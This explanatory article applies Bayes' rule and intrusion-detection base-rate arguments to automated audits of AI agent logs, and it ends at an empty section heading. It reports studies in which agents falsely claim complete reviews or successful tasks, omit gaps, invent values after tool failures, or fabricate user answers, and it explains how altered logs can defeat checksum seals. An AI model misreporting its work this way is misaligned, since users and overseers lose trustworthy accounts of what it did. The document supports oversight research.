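# Base rates and false alarms in automated audits of AI agent logs

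## What an agent log records and how an automated audit works

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads the instructions, calls a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reads the result and picks its next step, until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit. Programmers give agents whole jobs and come back later to a short message about the outcome. The agent log is a fuller, stored record of the run. It contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and any notes the agent wrote. Companies, researchers and government evaluators search these logs for skipped steps and for statements that do not match what happened. There are too many logs for people to read, so a program usually searches them first, and people look at what it marks.

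The program misses some faulty logs and flags some sound ones. If faulty logs are rare, even a small error rate among the far more numerous sound logs can produce most of the flags. Specialists in computer intrusion detection encountered this problem long before anyone audited AI agents.

### One run and its records

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents. An agent added four to-do files to a project that already had six, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how 6 had become 14, the agent listed the directory, counted ten files and corrected itself.

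A run like this leaves three kinds of record. The harness, the software that carries messages between the model and its tools, writes the events: each tool call with its arguments, each result, and usually timestamps and other technical data. In the to-do run, the events include the creation of the four files. The agent also writes its own entries, such as plans, task lists and progress notes. This project's count was in a file called STATE.md, which also had the wrong number. The third record is the report, the agent's closing message to the user.

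The agent writes its own notes and report, but the harness records the events, so an auditor can check the agent's text against those events. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for thousands of SWE-chat sessions. The finished code is a poor substitute for the events. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs* that a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) does not show which files the agent read, which commands it ran or what it did when the tests failed.

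### Omissions, false entries and altered records

An omission is an action, a problem or a gap in the work that the log or the report leaves out. Suppose that one of the four to-do files had failed to save, and the agent had reported on the other three without mentioning the failure. Not every omission is a fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mention only about one action in eleven. A report that covered all eleven would be nearly as long as the log. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which omissions count as faults. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) settled this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by asking agents to review a set of files and report how they had scoped the review. If an agent left files unopened, they classed its response as an admission if it disclosed the gap, an omission if it did not mention the gap,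 and an overclaim if it said the review was complete.

The harness can also leave things out of the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an argument that the harness did not accept, the harness refused the reply and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. As a result, the records of 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls. Every statement in such a record is true, but a reader cannot tell from it that something is missing.

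The "14" in the to-do run is a false entry, meaning a statement that contradicts what happened, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It looks like an honest counting mistake. Agents can also make honest mistakes because a tool gave them misleading output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text an agent reads, and looks for output that hides, for example, that a list of results is incomplete. If a directory listing were cut off without notice, an agent could report a wrong total that matched everything it had seen.

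If a log has been altered, the evidence itself is wrong. If somebody edited the stored directory listing so that it showed fourteen files, the report and the log would agree, and both would be wrong. Editing an unprotected log takes little skill. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. A cryptographic seal, such as a chain of checksums over the entries, helps only against changes made after the entries are sealed. Dai and colleagues added such a seal to a harness, then made the harness record false entries in 28 runs. It dropped a reply in half of the runs and invented a sentence in the other half, and the seal verified every time.

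Falsification is a narrower category. It means making a false entry or omission, or altering a record, in order to mislead. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, also includes purpose in its definition, under which the agent misrepresents the situation in pursuit of its objectives. Its example is an agent that claims a download succeeded after the tool has reported that the file does not exist. An auditor who finds that claim in a log sees only a mismatch between a statement and a tool result, as with the miscounted to-do list, and needs other evidence to establish that the agent meant to mislead.

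An audit can seldom tell whether a false log entry is a deliberate falsification. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that observers are often unsure what goal an AI system is pursuing and what it believes, so several explanations fit the same act. The most convincing evidence is an action that contradicts a belief the system has asserted. An agent would provide such evidence if it counted ten files, wrote "14" and then edited the listing to match, but a wrong number alone is not enough. Smyth and colleagues make no inference about intent and count a response as an overclaim if it reports work that the transcript shows the agent did not do. Most audit measurements are of this kind. They give the frequency of omissions and false entries, but usually not how many of them are falsifications.

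### Why a program reads the logs first

*TraceLab* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex, two common coding agents, save a full log of every session unless the user changes the setting. Its sample of 4,265 sessions contains 432,510 tool calls, about 101 per session. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions with 75.6 million log entries from GitHub's platform for cloud agents, all from public repositories. A person reading one entry per second for 2,000 hours a year would need more than ten years to read them all. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions single runs in which agents take thousands of actions and produce millions of tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning.

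An auditor who reads only a random sample of logs can find common faults but will usually miss rare ones. If 2 percent of logs are faulty, a random sample of twenty will contain no faulty log about two times in three. In its late 2025 guidance, *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behavior and that manual review could be "prohibitively time-consuming."

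The fullest current guide is *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, the evaluator METR and several other institutions. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents it as a continuation of the center's earlier advice. The seven steps run from defining the purpose of the analysis, through reading some logs by hand, to building a detector and checking it against human labels. The guide states that much of its knowledge comes from informal experiments, and its open questions include how much detectors get worse as logs get longer.

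MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, plans to examine how logging should change for incidents that involve AI. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a change that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes to an executive order.

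### From the log to a decision

The auditor first gathers the logs, puts them into one format and removes private data. Kirgis and colleagues divide the material into inputs, execution and outputs, and insist that no significant part of the run be missing. Instructions are easy to lose. Richards and colleagues note that GitHub's session records often lack the custom instruction file or the comment thread the agent was working from. Without those instructions, an auditor may not know that the user told the agent to skip a test.

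Next, a detector scans the logs and flags suspect ones. A detector can be a fixed rule that searches for certain words, or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to read the log and give a verdict. While developing its system, CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" detectors, since its staff could weed out false flags later but could not recover cases the detectors had missed. Some audits add a second automated pass before a person reviews the logs. CAISI runs several reviewer models independently and combines their scores, which reduces the effect of an occasional error by any one model. The models also return message numbers so that a human reviewer can go straight to the relevant part of the log.

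The reviewer then has to decide whether the flag is correct, and the work this takes varies widely. For the to-do list, one directory listing is enough. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." It had done all of this, but the pull request the user cared about tracked a branch in a different copy of the repository, and the changes had not arrived there. To discover this, a reviewer must look up where the pull request points and compare it with where the agent pushed. In a third case, the agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy," but the health check, though real, was of the previous version.

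Yang and colleagues use cases like these to derive a list of what to inspect. To check a claim of completion, the reviewer needs the original requirements and the conditions under which the work was tested. To check a reported number or test result, the reviewer needs the full output, which may no longer exist. One agent had filtered a code checker's output down to a single line and then reported "All clean." If the agent credits a result to a particular file or version, the reviewer has to confirm that the evidence belongs to it, and a causal explanation needs evidence that rules out other causes. Of the 395 disputed claims the researchers collected, 56 remained unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. The disputed claims were ones that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected, so flags on claims that nobody has challenged may well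 be harder to settle.

The decision depends on what the audit is for. A developer may reject the work or ask for a correction, and an evaluator may exclude the run from the results. The audit also needs a separate policy for flags that nobody can confirm or rule out, because counting them as faults produces different statistics from counting them as false alarms.

### Four outcomes and four rates

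When a detector checks a log, there are four possible outcomes. It can flag a faulty log (a true flag), flag a sound log (a false flag), pass a sound log (a true pass) or pass a faulty log (a false pass). Reviewers see only the flagged logs, so Dubois and colleagues advise auditors to check a sample of unflagged logs too, to find out how many faults the detector missed.

The counts below are invented for illustration. An auditor has 1,000 logs, of which 20 contain the fault in question.

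| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound logs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all audited logs that really contain the fault, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Real base rates can be similar. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's test logs and found that agents had cheated to reach a solution in 0.1 to 4.8 percent of them, depending on the test and the form of cheating. These figures are lower bounds, and they measure cheating rather than false reporting.

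The detection rate is the share of faulty logs that the detector flags, 18 of 20, or 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound logs that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 18 of 67, or about 27 percent. People easily mistake the false-alarm rate for the share of flags that are wrong. In the table that share is nearly three in four, because the 5 percent applies to 980 sound logs and the 90 percent to only 20 faulty ones. Bayes' rule relates precision to the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, and the share of logs that are faulty.

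All four rates also depend on whether the audit counts logs or entries, so per-log and per-entry figures are not interchangeable. For example, if an audit covers a single log of a hundred entries and one entry is false, 100% of the logs are faulty but only 1% of the entries are.

Kirgis and colleagues advise auditors looking for rare and dangerous events, such as an agent deleting a database, to worry mainly about missed cases, because reviewers can easily separate true flags from false ones by hand. This works well for an event that leaves an unmistakable command in the log and rarely triggers a false flag, but an omission leaves no such command. A detector with the rates in the table would raise about 31,000 false flags if it checked all the sessions that Richards and colleagues collected and 2 percent of them were faulty. For each false flag, a reviewer would have to look up what the agent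 had actually done.

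## Why most flags are false when falsification is rare

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 logs a week, and 100 of them (0.1 percent) contain a falsification. The company's detector has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 falsified logs, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 logs, producing 999 false flags. Reviewers therefore get 1,089 flags, of which 90 are correct, so the precision is 8.3 percent.

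The numbers are invented, but they describe a decent detector. It judges 98,991 of the 100,000 logs correctly, an accuracy of 99 percent. A program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.9 percent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure of intrusion detectors for this reason. Accuracy gives ignoring a harmless event the same weight as catching an attack, and harmless events are vastly more common.

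### Bayes' rule in probability and odds form

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A share *b* of all logs is faulty and the detector flags a share *d* of those, so true flags amount to *b* × *d* of all logs. The sound logs make up 1 − *b* of the total and the detector flags a share *f* of them, so false flags amount to (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags:

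precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the company's numbers this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083. The formula is a case of Bayes' rule, usually written

P(fault | flag) = P(fault) × P(flag | fault) / P(flag)

where the bar means "given". Developers who test a detector on logs whose status they know measure P(flag | fault), which is the detection rate. A reviewer looking at a flag wants the reverse, P(fault | flag), and cannot get it from the detector's test results without a figure for the base rate.

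The same rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of a fault are the probability that a log is faulty divided by the probability that it is sound. Before the detector runs, they are *b* / (1 − *b*), or 1 to 999 in the example. After a flag, the probability of a fault is *b* × *d* / P(flag) and the probability of a sound log is (1 − *b*) × *f* / P(flag). Dividing one by the other removes P(flag):

odds after a flag = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*

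The second factor, *d* / *f*, is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often the detector flags a faulty log as a sound one. Here it is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90 whatever the base rate is. Odds of 1 to 999 rise to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the starting odds are above 1 to 90, a base rate of about 1.1 percent.

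### Changing one number at a time

The table starts from the company's week and changes a single rate in each row.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Detection rate 45% | 45 | 999 | 4.3% |
| Detection rate 99% | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| Detection rate 100% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| False-alarm rate 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate 0.5% | 90 | 500 | 15.3% |
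| False-alarm rate 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| False-alarm rate 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| Base rate 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Base rate 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| Base rate 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 82.6% |

Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent barely improves precision, because it adds only ten true flags to about a thousand false ones. In the odds form, *d* can grow from 0.90 to at most 1, a factor of 1.11, while *f* can in principle shrink by a factor of 100. Better detection helps more when the detector is weak. Doubling the detection rate from 45 to 90 percent nearly doubles the precision, though only from 4.3 to 8.3 percent.

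Raising the detection rate also tends to produce more false alarms. Many detectors score each log and flag those above a threshold, so the simplest way to catch more faults is to lower the threshold, but then more sound logs exceed it too. If a lower threshold caught 99 of the 100 faulty logs but flagged 3 percent of the sound ones, the precision would fall to 3.2 percent.

Precision is still not the right thing to maximize. *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (Gu, Fogla and colleagues, 2006) compares two hypothetical intrusion detectors at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The first misses 1 percent of intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent. The second misses 30 percent and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Although the second misses far more intrusions, it has higher precision, 0.70 percent against 0.49 percent, because it raises half as many false alarms.

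Gu and colleagues propose a different score, called intrusion detection capability. They treat the true status of each event as a random variable X and the detector's output as Y, and divide the mutual information I(X;Y) by the entropy H(X). The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of the uncertainty about X that the detector's output removes. The detector that misses 1 percent scores higher on this measure, at 0.49 against 0.34. The score still responds much more to false alarms than to misses when intrusions are rare. If both rates start at 10 percent, cutting false alarms to 1 percent raises the score from 0.14 to 0.31, while cutting misses to 1 percent raises it only to 0.18.

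The detector's designer does not control the base rate, the only such quantity in the formula, and the base rate in test sets is often far from the real one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector for silent failures, which are runs where an agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and still gives a fluent answer. In their test set, 87 percent of runs were failures. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the detector caught 63 percent of the failures, and 98 percent of its flags were correct. At the same two rates, 25 percent of flags would be correct if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent if 1 percent did.

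Such test sets are common in this field. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. (An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a web page.) In test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with ordinary runs, the abnormal runs made up 16 to 86 percent of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

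Many evaluations avoid the problem by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it doesn't show how many flags will be false. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained has a high AUROC of 0.879. But at the threshold they fixed in training, it caught 77 percent of attacked runs and flagged 19 percent of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a run was attacked by only about four. If 2 percent of runs are attacked, the detector raises about twelve false alerts for every true one. At the company's base rate of 0.1 percent, only 0.4 percent of its flags are correct.

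### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He extended it a year later in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is.

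Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of having the disease. The odds of disease are 1 to 9,999 before the test, and a positive result multiplies them by 99, which gives 1 to 101.

He then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The installation produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day, and he assumes two attempted intrusions a day. From an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs, he estimates that each one affects ten records. Twenty of the million records therefore belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. To count alarms, he groups the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, two of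 which are intrusions, so the base rate stays the same.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. On an average day it raises two true alarms and one false one, a precision of about 66 percent. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent, precision is about 58 percent. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so precision falls to about 2 percent even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector's performance is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognizes intrusions. In his scenario, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000 per event.

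That requirement depends partly on a judgment about how many false alarms people will tolerate. Bayes' rule gives the precision for any set of rates, but it doesn't determine what precision is good enough. Axelsson thought a security officer would stop trusting the system if half its alarms were false. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run comparable experiments in intrusion detection.

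Most detectors of the time did not meet this standard. In the published results that Axelsson examined, anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal behavior, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the target. It looked for known attack patterns in simulated traffic. More than twenty years later, Erbacher calculated that a false-positive rate of 0.37 percent, typical of recent machine-learning detectors, would produce roughly 442,000 false alarms an hour on a network that receives about 120 million packets an hour.

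Researchers use "false alarm rate" to mean different things, so figures from different papers can't always be compared directly. Erbacher found papers that use the term for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, for the share of alarms that are false, and for the share of attacks that the detector misses. For the company's detector, those three numbers are 1 percent, 92 percent and 10 percent. Axelsson formally defines the rate in the first sense, but he also writes of a "50% false alarm rate" to mean that half the alarms are false.

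### The false-alarm rate that a target precision requires

Rearranging the odds form gives the highest false-alarm rate that is compatible with a target precision *p*:

*f* = *d* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For 50 percent precision, the last factor is 1, so the company would need a false-alarm rate of 0.9 × 1/999, or about 0.09 percent. That would produce 90 false flags a week alongside the 90 true ones. For 90 percent precision, it would need a ninth of that rate, about 0.01 percent, or ten false flags a week. The present detector raises 999, so it would have to cut its false flags to about a hundredth of that number while still catching as many faulty logs.

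The next table gives the required rate at other base rates, with the detection rate still at 90 percent.

| Base rate | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.53% |

As a rule of thumb, a detector needs a false-alarm rate slightly below the base rate for half its flags to be right. Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 is half his base rate, which with perfect detection gives two true alarms for each false one. Because the required rate depends on the base rate, his figure would be needlessly strict for an auditor looking for a fault that appears in one log out of a hundred.

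A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to demonstrate. Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector that classified runs by their wording, and it flagged none of 825 harmless test runs. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.4 percent, which would leave the precision at only about 15 percent if the base rate were 0.1 percent. The detector had also learned the peculiarities of its benchmark and did no better than chance on another. To show with 95 percent confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent, an auditor would need to test about 30,000 logs known to be sound without a single false flag.

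### Counting by log or by entry

These calculations assume that the detector gives one verdict per log. Many detectors instead check each entry separately, so their false-alarm rates are per entry. A rate of 0.1 percent per entry is much worse than the company's 1 percent per log, because a log has many entries and each one can trigger a false alarm.

If the detector's errors are independent, a sound log with 500 entries has a 0.999^500, or 61 percent, chance of getting no false flags. The other 39 percent of such logs get at least one. If all of the company's logs were this long, about 39,300 sound logs would be flagged each week. Even if the detector also flagged all 100 faulty logs, only about one flagged log in 394 would be faulty.

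The chance of at least one false flag in a log is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is now the false-flag rate per entry and *n* is the number of entries. At the same per-entry rate, a log of 119 entries, the average in the GitHub collection of Richards and colleagues, has an 11 percent chance of a false flag. To keep that chance at 1 percent for a 500-entry log, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 entry in 50,000.

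The base rate also depends on whether the unit is a log or an entry. Suppose each of the company's 100 faulty logs contains one false entry among its 500. The week's logs then hold 50 million entries, 100 of them false, for a base rate of 2 in a million, one-tenth of Axelsson's. A detector that finds 90 of those false entries and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest raises about 50,000 false flags, and its precision per entry is 0.18 percent.

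Intrusion detection has the same ambiguity. Gu and colleagues point out that the detector Snort examines single packets, while Bro examines flows, the streams of packets that make up a connection. Axelsson concedes that he "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing his unit at ten records, and that a detailed study would use different units for different detectors and intrusions. His base rate is the same for records and events only because each of his intrusions fills exactly one event.

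The 39 percent figure is weakest in its assumption that errors are independent. An unusual file format or an odd instruction can trigger a detector repeatedly within one log, so false flags tend to cluster. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this on agent runs with a median of 23 scored steps, using a detector with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step. If errors had been independent, about 69 percent of the harmless runs would have had at least one flag, but 59 percent did.

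Clustering changes how many logs contain false flags, but not the average number of false flags. In the most extreme case, the detector would flag either all 500 entries of an honest log or none of them, so a per-entry rate of 0.1 percent would affect only 0.1 percent of honest logs. If it never flagged more than one entry in a log, the same rate would affect 50 percent. An auditor who needs the per-log rate therefore has to measure it on whole logs.

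### How far the comparison with intrusion detection holds

Bayes' rule holds for any detector, but Axelsson's numbers describe a hypothetical installation in the 1990s. He calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. The base rate for agent logs may be far higher than his. The company's 0.1 percent is fifty times as high, and most of its flags are false only if the true rate is below 1.1 percent. The cheating rates that CAISI found in its own test logs range from 0.1 to 4.8 percent, so some are below that threshold and some are above it.

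Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more audit records while intrusions would not increase as quickly. This argument applies less readily to agent logs, because each additional run gives an agent another chance to misreport its work. The number of faulty logs may well grow in proportion to the total, leaving the base rate per log unchanged. If runs get longer, however, the base rate per entry can still fall.

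A further assumption is that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when the detector moves from a test set to real logs. But the false-alarm rate is an average over many kinds of sound log, so it changes with the mix. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that, with 2 percent of runs attacked, its precision would be 11.7 percent if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent if all were hard. The company's false-alarm rate could likewise rise from 1 percent to 3 percent if its agents' work changed, even with the same detector.

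Axelsson treats each event as either an intrusion or not, and notes that this is a simplification. It fits agent logs even less well, because an honest mistake and a falsification can look identical. Suppose that, besides the 100 falsified logs, another 400 of the company's logs contain honest false entries, and the detector flags 90 percent of those too. Of its 1,445 flags, 90 are on falsified logs, 360 on logs with honest mistakes and 995 on logs with nothing wrong. Precision is 31 percent if any false entry counts as a correct detection, but 6 percent if only falsification counts. An auditor who quotes a precision should say which fault it refers to.

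A flag can be useful even when most flags are false. In the original example, eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, but a flag still raises the chance that a log is faulty from 0.1 percent to 8.3 percent. The 1,089 flagged logs include 90 faulty ones, whereas reviewers would expect to find one if they picked the same number of logs at random. The company's detector gets about 0.48 on the score that Gu and colleagues devised, which means its flags remove nearly half of the uncertainty about which logs are faulty.

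The absence of a flag is also informative, though less than it seems. Of the 98,911 logs that the detector passes, ten are faulty, or about 1 in 9,900. An auditor could truthfully report that 99.99 percent of the passed logs are sound, but 99.9 percent of all the logs were sound before the detector ran. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When faults are rare, nearly all the logs that a detector passes will be sound for almost any detector, even one that misses most of the faults.

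The precision an audit needs depends on what the company does with a flagged run. An 8 percent chance of falsification may be reason enough to open the log and compare the agent's report with the tool results. It would be a poor reason to discard the run automatically, because the company would throw away eleven sound runs for each faulty one. Similarly, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector of silent failures to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

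## How often agents omit or misstate what they did

Published figures for false or incomplete reporting by AI agents range from under 0.5 percent to over 80 percent. The studies differ in their agents and tasks, in what they count, and in the total they divide by. Some divide the number of runs with a false or incomplete report by all runs, some divide it by failed runs only, and some count user complaints. To apply Bayes' rule to an audit of all logs, an auditor needs the share of all runs that have such a report.

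### Unfinished file reviews

OverclaimBench, a test suite by Smyth and colleagues, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. One task is to look for security problems in a billing service, and another is to decide whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off. The agents could have finished the reviews, because the researchers didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and they kept the collections small enough for the models to take in whole. Each of the twelve models attempted every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

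A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appears in no other file. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. A judge model then compared each report with the list of unread files. The agent disclosed the unread files in 152 of the 774 runs, and the other 622 reports were misleading. The rate of misleading reports depends on which of the 622 an auditor counts and on the number of runs used as the denominator.

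| What counts as a fault | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| No mention of the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Either | 622 | 54.6% | 80.4% |

The last column is useful only to an auditor who already knows which reviews are incomplete.

The definition also changes how models compare. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 100 runs, the fewest of any model, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 36. But Grok-4.6 omitted the gap from its report in another 54 runs, while Opus 5 had no such omissions. If omissions count, Grok-4.6 has 62 faulty reports and Opus 5 still has 36.

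In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to hand parts of the review to subagents (further agents that the main one directs) or to do all the work themselves, with 600 runs under each instruction. With delegation, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent, but the share of all runs with misleading reports fell from 46 to 30.5 percent.

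Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent. The study's figures come from long, tedious reviews. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent work.

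### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. A program identifies failed runs by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. A "false success" is a failed run in which the agent tells the customer that the job is done. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that the database does not contain.

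Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agent's last message for phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" counted as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases with both kinds of phrase or neither. A human reader agreed with 92 of 100 sampled false-success labels.

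The last column below divides the false successes by all runs in each domain.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.4% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% |

Telecom agents failed half as often as retail agents, and when they failed they rarely claimed success. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since only one domain allows such checks and it contains just 15 false successes.

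Suppose a company runs the same detector on retail and telecom logs. The detector catches 80 percent of false successes and flags 5 percent of all other runs, which is somewhat better than the detectors Advani trained. Of 10,000 retail runs, about 1,040 are false successes. The detector flags about 835 of these and 450 other runs, so about 65 percent of its flags are correct. Of 10,000 telecom runs, only 37 are false successes. The detector flags about 30 of these and 500 other runs, so about 6 percent of its flags are correct. A flag multiplies the odds of a false success by 16, so most flags are correct only where the base rate is above 5.9 percent.

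The telecom figure depends on how Advani labeled the runs. About 80 of the failed telecom runs were ambiguous. If all of them were false successes, the base rate would be 2.3 percent and the precision about 28 percent. The phrase search may also count some truthful messages. An agent that cancels the wrong order and reports "your order has been cancelled" has failed the task, but the cancellation did happen.

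Advani found a much higher figure on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, or 75.8 percent, the agent recorded "success". These false successes made up 71 percent of all the successes the agents recorded, and 41 percent of all runs with the two agent designs Advani included. The other two designs never recorded a failure, so their status doesn't show how the agent judged its own work. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

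### Tools that return nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked agents for exact values, such as an account balance, that only one tool could supply. The tool never returned a usable value, so the agents had no way to get the right answer. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as a policy that didn't exist. They did not test for intent, so an agent that repeated a garbled string as if it were the balance also counted as dishonest.

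On 688 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses 10.2 percent of the time under a neutral prompt. The rate was 14.1 percent under a prompt like those companies use, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It was 24.7 percent under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The researchers used a simpler procedure for the CrewAI test, so that comparison is rough.

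The largest difference came from whether the tool's output marked the call as failed. Under the company-style prompt, the model gave no dishonest responses in 172 tasks where the tool returned an error status. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate of dishonest responses was 45 percent if a redaction mark replaced the value, 23 percent if garbled characters did, and 3.5 percent if the output visibly broke off before the value.

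Six of the benchmark's eight failure types have an "ok" status, and the 14.1 percent rate depends on that proportion. The rate would have been zero if every failure had come with an error status, and about 19 percent if none had. Dishonest responses also fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent when Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin every answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed.

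*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a real case of this kind. A user started a planning session in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the user's decisions. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an acknowledgment but no answer. The agent made up an answer each time, wrote the "decisions" into a file for other agents to follow, and committed the file to the project. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

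The percentages from Sethi and colleagues apply only when a tool has failed. To get a base rate per log, an auditor has to multiply them by the share of logs that contain such a failure. If that share were 2 percent, a rate of 14.1 percent would mean a false statement in about 0.3 percent of logs.

### Real coding sessions

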